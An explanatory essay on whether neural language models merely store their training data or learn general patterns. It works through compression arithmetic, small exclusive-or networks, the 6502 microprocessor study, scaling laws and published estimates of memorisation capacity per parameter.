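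The calculator also causes trouble for the database comparison, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the file contains a million additions of two five-digit numbers picked at random. There are 90,000 such numbers, so recording one takes log₂ 90,000, or about 16.5 bits, and the two numbers in each line take 33. No compression scheme can avoid this cost. The answers are another matter:

- A program that knows nothing about addition has to store each answer, at about 17 bits apiece. That makes 17 million bits, or roughly two megabytes.
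- A program that can add stores no answers at all. It needs only the instructions for adding, which might take a few hundred bytes.
- A program might have picked up only that the last digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. This saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits a line, and it still has to store the rest.

All three programs can restore the same file exactly. When given a new sum, the first has no answer, the second gets it right, and the third gets the last digit right but can only guess the others. Someone who had studied only the file could not tell which program was running.

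The critic's general objection is that training data does not dictate how a network should compress it, and networks trained on the same data can turn out differently. For example, larger networks often play chess better than smaller ones trained on the same games. To find out what a network has learned from its data, we have to study the algorithm it uses to compress the data.

One of the critic's examples is a program that scores a chess position by adding up the values of the pieces, such as three points for a knight and five for a rook. This is drastic compression, since any two boards with the same pieces get the same score, wherever the pieces stand. The rule also applies to boards nobody has seen before, and it fails in a predictable way, because it gives a safe rook the same value as one about to be captured.

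In another example, a developer builds a database of chess positions and their results, and adds a hidden feature. If a position is not in the database, the program tries every possible sequence of two moves and reports a win if they all lead to one. The user cannot tell whether an answer came from a record or from the search, or whether the search went two moves deep or three. Reading every record in the database would not help. Guest and colleagues are right that readers can ignore a library's query language, but that is because people designed it and know what it does, whereas nobody designed the way a trained network gets from a question to an answer.

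None of this proves that language models do anything clever. A network may compress its data by crude means, and the critic agrees that small networks often seem limited to correlations and simple pattern matching. But even if a network is a kind of database, we still do not know how it works.

Guest and colleagues' other favourite comparison, with logistic regression, actually fits badly with the database. Logistic regression estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, for instance whether a student passes an exam after *x* hours of study:

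p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Fitting it to the records of a thousand students sets just two numbers. One is μ, the number of hours at which the chance of passing is even, and the other is *s*, which controls how gradually the chance rises. If μ is 10 and *s* is 2, someone who studies for 12 hours has a 73% chance. Nobody could recover a single student's record from those two numbers, and the formula covers 12 hours even if no student in the data studied for that long. The fitted formula has kept a pattern and thrown the cases away. The critic quotes Guest and colleagues as calling neural networks "turbo-charged statistical models". If that is what they are, we should expect them to keep patterns too, and then they do not exclusively house data. (Whether understanding one such formula amounts to understanding a network built from billions of similar pieces is a further dispute.)

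### Explaining behaviour by the training data

People who hold the second position take it for granted that networks learn patterns. The commenter 1a3orn set it out in December 2023 under *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, while complaining that people use "understand" too loosely. 1a3orn suggested that understanding a forward pass could mean replacing a causal diagram that has a vast number of tangled parts with one that has a handful of labelled parts, and then being able to reason about what happens without the original. In that sense we do not understand the weather, the immune system, any other person's brain or the flow of gas inside a jet engine, though 1a3orn is still comfortable getting on a plane.

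1a3orn's explanation is that we can control a process at one point without being able to control it at every point. Nobody can steer the exhaust of a rocket after ignition, but engineers can change the rocket so that the exhaust does what they want. In the same way, nobody can predictably alter a finished language model without training it, but developers can alter a model during training in ways that are "really pretty predictable". 1a3orn backed this up with four predictions:

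1. Every language model that is good at chess has a lot of chess in its training data, without exception.
2. The first language models that are good agents, able to carry out tasks of many steps, will have had a lot of agent-like training data. They will be best in the areas where they have the most data of high quality.
3. With enough data of that kind, developers could make a very effective agent that does badly on MMLU compared with GPT-4. (MMLU is a multiple-choice test of textbook knowledge.) They would do it by choosing data for its usefulness to an agent.
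4. Even when interpretability is something like 20 times better, and people can edit the weights directly, they will usually still give models new behaviour by training them.

The first three are about which abilities a developer gets from which data, and the last is about which tool developers will prefer. Anyone can check them without examining a model's internals, but they are fairly coarse. Someone who knows that a model was trained on a lot of chess may expect it to play well, but could not say which move it will choose or what kind of trap it will miss.

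1a3orn had the impression that about ten times as many safety researchers were working on interpretability as on how models generalise from data, and called this a huge blind spot. One reader answered that interpretability is itself a way to study generalisation. The reader compared it to finding out how a car performs, which involves measuring how it accelerates and turns, but also looking under the bonnet and learning something about roads, which stood for the training data. Another reader argued that a model can extrapolate well only if it has built an accurate picture of the world, and could not easily think of a way to study such pictures without much better interpretability. A third suggested working out what an efficient picture of the world has to look like without studying the models.

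The rocket comparison is helpful up to a point. Engineers can fire an engine on a test stand under much the same conditions that it will meet in flight, but people ask language models questions that nobody has tried before. How a model handles them depends on how it generalises, and 1a3orn complained that too few people study this. The position is therefore partly a claim about how much we can already predict, and partly a proposal to study generalisation so that we can predict the rest.

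James Betker had gone further a few months earlier, in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker observed that nearly every model trained on the same dataset, with enough parameters and training time, ended up at the same point, and that large image generators with quite different architectures produced the same images. Betker concluded that the dataset, and "nothing else", determines a model's behaviour, and that names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets.

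Betker's observation conflicts less than it seems to with the critic's claim that the same data can give different networks. Betker is describing networks that are big enough and have trained for long enough. When a larger network learns more than a smaller one from the same chess games, the smaller one has presumably not reached that point. The observation is also about outputs, and two systems can produce the same outputs by different methods, just as a cash register could add in some other way than a child with a pencil. Those methods can give different outputs on inputs unlike anything in the dataset, where the data no longer determines the right output. The post also reports one engineer's experience without measurements, which is not enough to support "nothing else".

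Betker sounds rather like Guest and colleagues when he says that the dataset is what matters. They all think people worry too much about the network and too little about the data. Guest and colleagues, though, think a network only stores data. 1a3orn expects a model trained on plenty of agent-like text to manage tasks that are not in that text, which it could not do if it only stored data.

The critic gave Claude a scene, supposedly from a fantasy novel, in which a soldier shouts at a large man called Crevyzik to run, and asked what was happening. Claude answered correctly that a soldier was urging Crevyzik to flee. The name almost certainly did not appear in the training text. A defender of the database could argue, perhaps rightly, that the text contains many scenes of soldiers shouting at people to run and that the network only had to fill in the name, but a stored scene with a blank that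 can hold any name is already a general pattern, if a modest one.

1a3orn's first prediction is consistent with both views, because a model with a lot of chess in its training data might play well either by recalling games or by having learned how to play. An opponent could test which it is doing by making odd moves until the board reaches a position that is not in any recorded game. Only a model that had learned to play would keep playing well from there, because a lookup table would have no entry for the position.

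## Whether knowing the parts tells us about the behaviour

Another reason Guest and colleagues compare neural networks with logistic regression is that a network consists largely of small units, each of which does nearly the same calculation as a logistic regression. Statisticians understand that calculation very well. Guest and colleagues ask, in a passage their critic quotes, what difference it makes if there are hundreds or thousands of units, and whether understanding one does not already amount to understanding many.

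### One unit and three units

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant and passes the total through a fixed curve. With two inputs, its output is

φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where φ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The parameters are the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. The curve φ turns a large negative total into almost 0, a large positive total into almost 1, and a total of 0 into exactly one half. The earlier formula for passing an exam is a unit with one input, a weight of 0.5 and a constant of −5. For 12 hours of study the total is 1, and φ(1) gives the same 73%. Meila sets the comparison of the two formulas as an exercise in slides for a university course. Most language models use a different curve and also have attention, but the arithmetic of both is simple, so the argument does not depend on these details.

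Now suppose we want an output near 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and near 0 when both are or neither is. Logicians call this exclusive-or. A light on a staircase with a switch at each end works this way. No single unit can do it. Its output is above one half only when the total is above 0, so the unit would have to meet four conditions:

- neither input is 1: b < 0
- only the first is 1: w₁ + b > 0
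- only the second is 1: w₂ + b > 0
- both are 1: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no choice of parameters satisfies both.

Three units are enough. Two of them read the inputs, and the third reads the outputs of those two:

- A = φ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 10), which is near 1 if at least one input is 1
- B = φ(20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30), which is near 1 only if both are
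- C = φ(20A − 20B − 10), which is near 1 if A is near 1 and B is not

If only the first input is 1, the totals in A and B are 10 and −10, and C's output is above 0.999. If both inputs are 1, A and B are both near 1 and cancel each other in C, which leaves C with a total of about −10 and an output near 0.

Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, explains that without the bend in the curve there would be little point in having more than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If we remove φ from all three units above, C is 390 whatever the inputs are.

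Exclusive-or also bears on another claim by Guest and colleagues, that networks "can only but provide correlations". Neither staircase switch alone correlates with the light, which is on in half the cases whether that switch is up or down. The network succeeds because A and B compute combinations of the inputs that relate to the answer. One could still call this a correlation, but that would not explain which combinations the network computes, which is what we would like to know about a large network.

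In this case, understanding one unit is nearly enough to understand all three, since anyone who understands φ can work through the nine parameters with a pencil. But "at least one and not both" explains the result much better than the nine numbers do, and it does not describe any single unit. It was also easy to find, because the parameters had been picked with it in mind. If the nine numbers were unfamiliar, we could still try all four inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, which is far too many to try.

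### What a network could compute

The critic replies that a group of units can do things that no single unit can. For example, a single logistic regression cannot even identify the legal moves in a chess position, but some networks play at expert level. Two mathematical results show how large the difference is.

One is universal approximation, meaning that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, to any precision. In the example above, A − B is near 1 when the inputs add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, and near 0 otherwise, so a pair of units can make a bump. With enough pairs, we can place bumps of different heights side by side to trace a curve, like the bars of a bar chart. Narrower bumps trace it more closely.

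The other is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A single forward pass of a language model lacks this ability because it cannot loop. Generating text creates a loop, since each pass reads the tokens that earlier passes produced.

These results show that a network need not be as limited as its units. We learn much less from them about any particular model, because they establish only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. Universal approximation also applies as much to simple procedures as to sophisticated ones. For example, it covers a network that acts as a lookup table, with one narrow bump at each training example and flat output everywhere else.

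The critic accepts that a given network may be too small for a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training searches all possible algorithms or only some of them. A network trained on the games of a player who always looks two moves ahead might learn to look two moves ahead. It might instead memorise the games, and then it would seem to look two moves ahead in those positions but play far worse in others. To work out what a network does compute from what it could compute, we would need to know which functions training tends to produce. Many researchers believe these are simple functions, but according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), they have made this precise only in highly specific settings.

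### Pendulums, weather and gases

Both sides also argue from physics. Guest and colleagues use the example of a double pendulum, and 1a3orn uses weather and rocket exhaust. These systems are hard to predict in detail because nobody can measure their starting state exactly, and small errors grow. But someone who has a language model's parameters and a prompt knows the starting state exactly, and can find the probability of every possible next token by running the model.

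We can therefore easily predict a model's response to any one prompt by running the model, but we lack an explanation shorter than the run itself. Meteorologists have such explanations for the weather, and can attribute a storm to a cold front meeting warm, moist air without following any molecules. The weather supports Ruthenis's argument better than 1a3orn's, because much of our understanding of it consists of concepts that lie between the molecule and the storm, and we mostly lack such concepts for language models.

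Flowing liquids are similar. Simon and colleagues mention the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate by multiplying a fluid's density, its speed and the width of the pipe, then dividing by the fluid's viscosity. The number is about 20,000 for water moving at one metre per second through a pipe two centimetres wide, and flow in a pipe usually becomes turbulent somewhere above 2,000. Nobody can work out the path of every swirl, but an engineer can be confident that there will be swirls, and that they would still form in a pipe half as wide if the water moved at the same speed.

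The critic prefers the example of a gas. Someone who understands how one billiard ball moves and collides understands a game of pool reasonably well. But physicists who knew how individual particles behave took a long time to work out how huge numbers of them behave together. Pressure and temperature are properties of many molecules together, not of a single molecule. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. Simon and colleagues list this law among many regularities that scientists observed first and only later explained by deeper principles.

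That history counts against the inference from one unit to many, but it also partly supports Guest and colleagues. The eventual explanation of Boyle's law needed only molecules and their motion. Likewise, nobody in this debate needs to suppose that a network contains anything besides its units and their parameters.

The comparison with gases has a weakness, however, because the units in a trained network have different weights. Averages capture nearly everything we want to know about a gas because its molecules are interchangeable, but what a network has learned consists of the differences between its units.

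Theorists have still had some success in describing units collectively, by imagining layers with infinitely many of them. In their first attempts, the mathematics became tractable, but the internal vectors hardly changed during training, so the imaginary networks could not learn new features as real ones do. Scaling the weights differently fixed this. It also lets engineers find a good learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. This helps them train a model but does not tell them what the model has learned.

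### A chip that engineers understand completely

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) wanted to test methods for studying the brain on an artificial system whose workings are fully known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I computer and, in almost identical form, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the silicon and mapped its 3,510 main transistors. The map was detailed enough to simulate the chip running three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and to record the state of every transistor.

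Jonas and Kording then studied the chip as if it were a brain. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. But these transistors do simple jobs that aren't specific to any game, such as part of an addition, and testing other games would have given a different list.

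Other methods produced results that looked just as promising. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in recordings of brains, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

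The methods found some real features of the chip, but none of them led to the explanation that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a circuit that can add them, and stores the result. Complete knowledge of the parts was enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour, but the standard methods still did not explain it.

The chip has such an explanation, so the study does not show that explanations of this kind cannot be found. Jonas and Kording blame current approaches, and suggest that researchers would have done better if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for circuits that add. Their data were also limited, because they simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. They mention artificial neural networks as another system people were struggling to understand,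 but they did not test one.

Jonas and Kording's result may not carry over to neural networks. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, argues that a computer is unusually hard to study from the outside because engineers keep its levels separate, so that people can design transistors without thinking about video games, and vice versa. In a brain or a neural network, learning adjusts the parts according to how well the whole performs, so the activity of a part should be more closely related to events outside the system. The writer offers this as a guess, but it fits the evidence. Researchers have found many more parts with a recognisable role in trained networks than Jonas and Kording found in the chip, including parts of Llama associated with dates and Bible verses. The writer still thinks that we understand the chip far better than a language model, and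 that nobody can explain either a brain or a language model as clearly as we can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

### The same architecture, different behaviour

The same chip ran all three games, so someone who knew every transistor but had not seen the program could not have predicted which game would appear. In a language model, the parameters play much the same role as the program. The main argument against explaining behaviour by architecture alone is that if two models have the same architecture but behave differently, the architecture cannot explain the difference.

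Changing one parameter is enough to change what the three exclusive-or units compute. If the weight on B in the last unit goes from −20 to 0, C is near 1 whenever at least one input is 1, including when both are. The units are connected in the same way as before, but the staircase light is now on when both switches are up.

Even the same behaviour on familiar cases does not guarantee the same procedure. Here is another network with the same wiring:

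- A = φ(20x₁ − 20x₂ − 10), near 1 if only the first input is 1
- B = φ(20x₂ − 20x₁ − 10), near 1 if only the second is
- C = φ(20A + 20B − 10), near 1 if either A or B is

Two networks give the same answers on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but one adds up the inputs and the other compares them. If both inputs are one half, the first gives almost 1 and the second almost 0. Someone who knew the architecture and all four correct answers could not have predicted which result a trained network would give.

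Conversely, networks with different architectures can behave alike. Simon and colleagues report that two quite different image-recognition designs do about equally well given the same computing power, data and training recipe. They also report that image generators with different architectures turn the same random starting noise into nearly identical pictures. This gives some experimental support to Betker's remark about image generators.

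*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar finding about language models by Mayilvahanan and others, that two models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ. The architecture still affects how low the loss gets. Lourie and colleagues tested whether the steps that rescale a network's vectors to a standard size should go before or after the other operations in each layer. Putting them before worked better as the models grew. The field had once taken years to settle this question. But once we know the data and the loss, knowing the architecture seems to add little to what we can say about a model's abilities in general.

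### What the architecture does explain

Some weaknesses follow from choices that engineers make before training, so explaining them does not require examining the parameters.

Spelling is the best-known example. Engineers also fix the tokenizer in advance, though it is separate from the network. It converts text into numbers, so the network receives the "appiness" in "unhappiness" as 66291, which doesn't show that the piece has two p's. A model can learn this only indirectly, from text that discusses or reveals the spelling. We can test this explanation by putting spaces between the letters. Most tokenizers will then give each letter its own token, and counting the letters should become easier.

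This explains why the task is harder for a model than it looks, but we can't predict from it whether a particular model will fail. One model may have learned the spelling of nearly every token, and another may have learned to write a word out letter by letter before counting. To find out, we have to test the model or know about its training.

A second weakness comes from the fixed number of layers. For a prompt of a given length, a forward pass takes the same number of steps whether the question is 2 + 2 or a long division. If a problem needs many steps that each depend on the last, there may not be enough layers to finish it in one pass. Writing out intermediate results helps, because each new token starts another pass that can use them. In a network with 100 layers, an answer that follows 1,000 tokens of working can use up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100. This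 is a good reason to expect models that write out their reasoning to do better on long calculations.

The architecture limits what a model can do, but we can't tell from it how close a model gets to that limit. A hundred layers can do a lot if the model learns to use them efficiently, for instance by working on several parts of a problem at once or recalling an intermediate result it has already learned. Two models with 100 layers could therefore differ greatly in what they can solve without writing anything down.

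The limit on context is the clearest case. A model can take in only so many tokens at a time, and anything beyond that has no effect on the output. If the first page of a long conversation no longer fits, and the program around the model does not put it back in some form, the model cannot quote from it, whatever its parameters. One reason for the limit is that the number of comparisons grows much faster than the length of the text. In the standard form of attention, each token draws on every earlier one, so 1,000 tokens need about half a million comparisons and 100,000 tokens need about five billion.

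But a context limit does not explain mistakes about text well within it. If all ten pages fit and a model still overlooks a sentence on page 3, the sentence was available to the network, so we have to look at how the parameters processed it. In general, architecture explains well why a task is difficult or impossible for every model of a certain design, but it is much less useful for explaining why one of them succeeds where another fails.

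### Laws of the whole

Simon and colleagues partly agree with each side. Like Guest and colleagues, they hold that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since the architecture, the data, the loss and the rule for adjusting the parameters are known, and researchers can record any weight or activation. But they also call our understanding "primitive", and note that engineers still discover training methods mostly by trial and error. They think the main obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*", because there are far too many parts, interacting in too many ways, for anyone to follow them individually.

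Some researchers propose looking for simple laws about totals and averages, as physicists did with gases. They call the resulting science learning mechanics. It is mainly about the training process and aims for numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong.

One such law involves the learning rate, η. Imagine that the loss depends on a single parameter x and equals (s/2)x², a valley that curves more sharply when s is larger. One training step changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but settles at the bottom. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves further and further from the bottom. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which here is 20. When researchers trained three kinds of image-recognition network with the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. There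 is no obvious reason why networks with a vast number of parameters should end up near this boundary, and no one would have discovered that these did by studying a single unit.

The best-known laws of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

L(p, d) = E + A/p^α + B/d^β

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training a range of models. Suppose, with made-up figures, that E is 2 bits per token, the other two terms are 0.4 each, and α and β are both one third. The loss is then 2.8. Using eight times as many parameters halves the term containing *p*, which lowers the loss to 2.6. Also using eight times as much text lowers it to 2.4. Training compute is proportional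 to *p* times *d*, so the last model takes 64 times as much computing to train as the first.

With a good estimate of the constants, engineers can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one, without knowing what any single unit in the model will do. But the constants are hard to estimate well. As Lourie and colleagues recount, an influential 2020 study concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, so developers trained models on too little text. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate.

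Lourie and colleagues trace much of the trouble with small models to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a reliable law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the smallest models had only 4 million parameters. Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. The law therefore describes well-tuned models, and an experiment that tries too few combinations can miss it.

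Nobody knows why the loss follows this formula or what determines the exponents. Simon and colleagues list several proposed explanations, based on the structure of the data or the way networks store features, but say that none reliably predicts the exponents in realistic cases. Scaling laws are in roughly the same position as Boyle's law before anyone could derive it from the behaviour of molecules.

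Scaling laws also predict a model's loss rather than its particular abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tests from an earlier scaling study changed as the models' loss improved. Only 18 of the tests, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate. Small differences between experiments also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Better measurement may remove some of this irregularity, but for now anyone forecasting a particular ability has to check first that it follows a trend.

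This is consistent with the finding that models with the same data and the same loss have similar abilities, because two models can resemble each other closely even if nobody could have predicted what either would be able to do. An average over all tokens can also hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1/1000 to 1. The loss on those tokens falls from about 10 bits to zero, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only about 0.001 bits. The hidden change matters because users care a great deal about which tokens a model gets right, whereas it rarely matters which molecules in a gas are moving fast.

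Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to answer such questions alone. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think research at all three levels will probably be necessary. They concede that learning mechanics is the furthest of the three from a model's behaviour, and that extending the theory to large language models will take considerable time.

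## The argument from memory limits

Engineers can use scaling laws to predict how low a model's loss will go, but not how the model reaches that loss. In principle, it could store its training text, or it could learn patterns that many texts share. In one popular argument, people try to settle which it does by comparing the size of the model with the size of the text, without looking inside the model.

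A short version appeared on the forum Hacker News in November 2025. A commenter called kryogen1c had argued that language models have no internal intelligence, because they rapidly turn to nonsense when they get less training data. Another commenter, hodgehog11, replied: "Since they are smaller than the dataset, they must have learned an internal algorithm." Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

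1. A model can store at most C bits of information about particular training examples.
2. Its training text contains far more than C bits.
3. During training, its loss over all that text fell far below a naive baseline, such as giving every token the same probability, and then levelled off.
4. A table of stored examples lowers the loss only on the examples it holds.
5. So the model must have learned regularities that examples share.

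This conclusion is weaker than hodgehog11's. If the argument works, it shows that a model has learned something general, but not how sophisticated that something is. For example, learning that "the" is a common word lowers a model's loss on nearly all English text, but nobody would call that a sophisticated algorithm.

A third commenter in the thread, nsagent, connected the idea with minimum description length, a way of comparing models by adding the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. A lookup table achieves little by this measure, because moving a passage out of the compressed file and into the model shortens the file but lengthens the model by about as much. The total goes down only if the model's contents help with many passages.

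### Measuring capacity with random strings

To measure C, researchers have to separate what a model has stored about particular examples from what it knows about text in general. They can't do this from its output alone. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that contains the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that produces the right digits may have either stored or calculated them.

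They therefore measure compression. A model holds information about a passage if the passage can be written in fewer bits with the model's help. To exclude general knowledge, they compare the model with a reference model that represents it. If a passage compresses to 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, the latter has memorised 50 bits of it. Any bits that the reference model also saves count as generalisation.

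With real text the answer depends on the choice of reference model. To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on random strings, which leave nothing to generalise about. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token came with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since log₂ 2,048 is 11, a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowing one string is no help in predicting another. For a dataset of N strings, the memorised information is the entropy of the data minus its code length under the model:

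M = 704N − (total loss of the model on the N strings, in bits)

A model that has learned nothing about the strings needs 704 bits to encode each one, so M is zero. If the model can reproduce all N strings, it needs almost no bits, and M is close to 704N.

The researchers trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each was trained for a million steps. Every network with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, M rose and then stopped at a ceiling that depended on the size of the network. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the amount in 36,000 of the strings. Across the networks, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

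Each parameter in these networks was a 16-bit number, but the researchers measured an average capacity of only 3.51 bits per parameter. When they used 32-bit numbers instead, the average rose only to 3.83 bits.

Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets, architectures or training methods. Their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also strictly a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the strings, and the argument needs an upper bound. A cruder upper bound holds for any training method. A model cannot hold more information about its training text than its parameters hold altogether, which is at most 16 bits for a 16-bit parameter.

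### Other estimates

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the capacity of language models at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They counted only facts that a model could use flexibly, such as that the capital of the USA is Washington D.C., which is a stricter test than reciting a string. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters has room for more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. The capacity is 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appears 100 times.

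The measured capacity varies with the set-up. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer networks that had to memorise random answers, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar test to adapters, small sets of extra parameters that engineers add to a finished model. It reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one model, as a lower bound. For some other models, the result on the largest dataset was zero. The adapters had learned what random strings are like in general, but had not brought any single string below 704 bits, the threshold for counting it as memorised.

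*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to undermine the idea that a model can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. The researchers generated random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn them all. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts it could learn grew exponentially with its width, meaning the length of its vectors. For 49,920 facts, the layer itself needed only 4,617 parameters.

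Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, because each object is one of 16,640 possibilities and so takes about 14 bits. That is about 150 bits for each parameter in the layer, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table that gives each token its starting vector. Every person or place in these experiments had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts, and at this size it contained 99% of the network's parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. This result does not support their suggestion that language models may be able to store considerably more than earlier studies estimated.

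### Eight billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, which would matter if the capacity of a language model were anywhere near the size of its training text. It isn't. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Spreading its capacity evenly over the text gives these figures:

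| Assumed capacity per parameter | Total capacity | Capacity per training token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) | 0.001 bits |
| 3.6 bits | 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) | 0.002 bits |
| 16 bits, the most a 16-bit number can hold | 128 billion bits (16 gigabytes) | 0.009 bits |
| 32 bits, the most a 32-bit number can hold | 256 billion bits (32 gigabytes) | 0.017 bits |

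A model that gives equal probability to each of 128,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 17 bits per token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits, as a rough figure for the training loss of a real language model. If the 8-billion-parameter model has a similar loss, it improves on the equal-probability model by about 14 bits per token. Stored examples could account for an average of about 0.002 bits per token of that improvement. Even if every bit of every 32-bit parameter stored training text, they could account for only 0.017 bits per token.

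The same figures fit nsagent's description. The training text takes up about 32 terabytes at 17 bits per token. (Morris and colleagues give its size as around 7 terabytes, which looks too low.) At 2.9 bits per token it shrinks to about 5.4 terabytes, and the model adds only 32 gigabytes. The model saves hundreds of times more space than it takes up, which is possible only if the same parameters help compress a great many passages.

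Much of any text is predictable, so 17 bits per token may exaggerate how much there is to store. After the model has predicted all it can, 2.9 bits per token remain. These still add up to 43 trillion bits, or about 1,500 times the capacity that Morris and colleagues' figure implies.

A model that stores an average of 0.002 bits per token could still have memorised some texts in full, because it could use its capacity very unevenly. At 2.9 bits per token, 29 billion bits are enough to store about 10 billion tokens word for word, if the model uses all its capacity for that. This is less than a thousandth of the training text but as long as tens of thousands of novels, so the argument is compatible with researchers extracting whole books from a model.

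### When the text outgrows the model

The arithmetic shows that a large language model cannot have stored most of its training text. To see what happens during training as a model runs out of storage capacity, Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with real text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Duplicates would have distorted the measurement, because a model that stores one copy of a passage also predicts the others. FineWeb had already been filtered for duplicates, but when the researchers cut its pages into 64-token pieces, 1–2% of the pieces were identical to others, so they removed those too.

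When trained on little text, the models mostly memorised it. As the amount of text grew, the total they memorised also grew, until it neared their capacity. With more text than that, the total memorised fell, and the models began to do better on text they had not seen.

The loss on held-out text showed double descent, a pattern in which the error on new examples usually falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The loss got worse as the size of the training data approached the model's capacity, and began to drop quickly just where the data exceeded that capacity. Researchers had seen such peaks before, but Morris and colleagues could measure both the data and the capacity in bits and compare them directly. Their results also explain kryogen1c's observation. A model trained on little text can lower its loss by memorising it, and then predicts other text poorly, but this does not tell us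 what the same network would do with more text.

Image generators behave similarly. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise. When the training set was small, the models mostly reproduced pictures from it, and as it grew, they increasingly produced new ones. Smaller models made this switch with fewer training pictures, as one would expect if they ran out of room to store pictures sooner. Near the switch, the models repeatedly produced some pictures that were not in the training set, so these were neither copies nor properly new.

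Morris and colleagues mention a theory that this happens because a model that can no longer store examples one by one has to share information between them to save space, which is generalising. This may well be right, but "has to" is too strong as a general rule, because models can generalise without running out of room, and running out of room doesn't always make them generalise.

Models can generalise even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Song and Ye trained small networks to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. They used half of all the possible problems for training and held out the rest. Some of the networks had, by their estimate, more than enough capacity to memorise every training answer, but they learned to solve the held-out problems just as soon as the training problems. Song and Ye suggest that small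 networks find the general method first because they memorise slowly, whereas large networks memorise quickly and may generalise only later.

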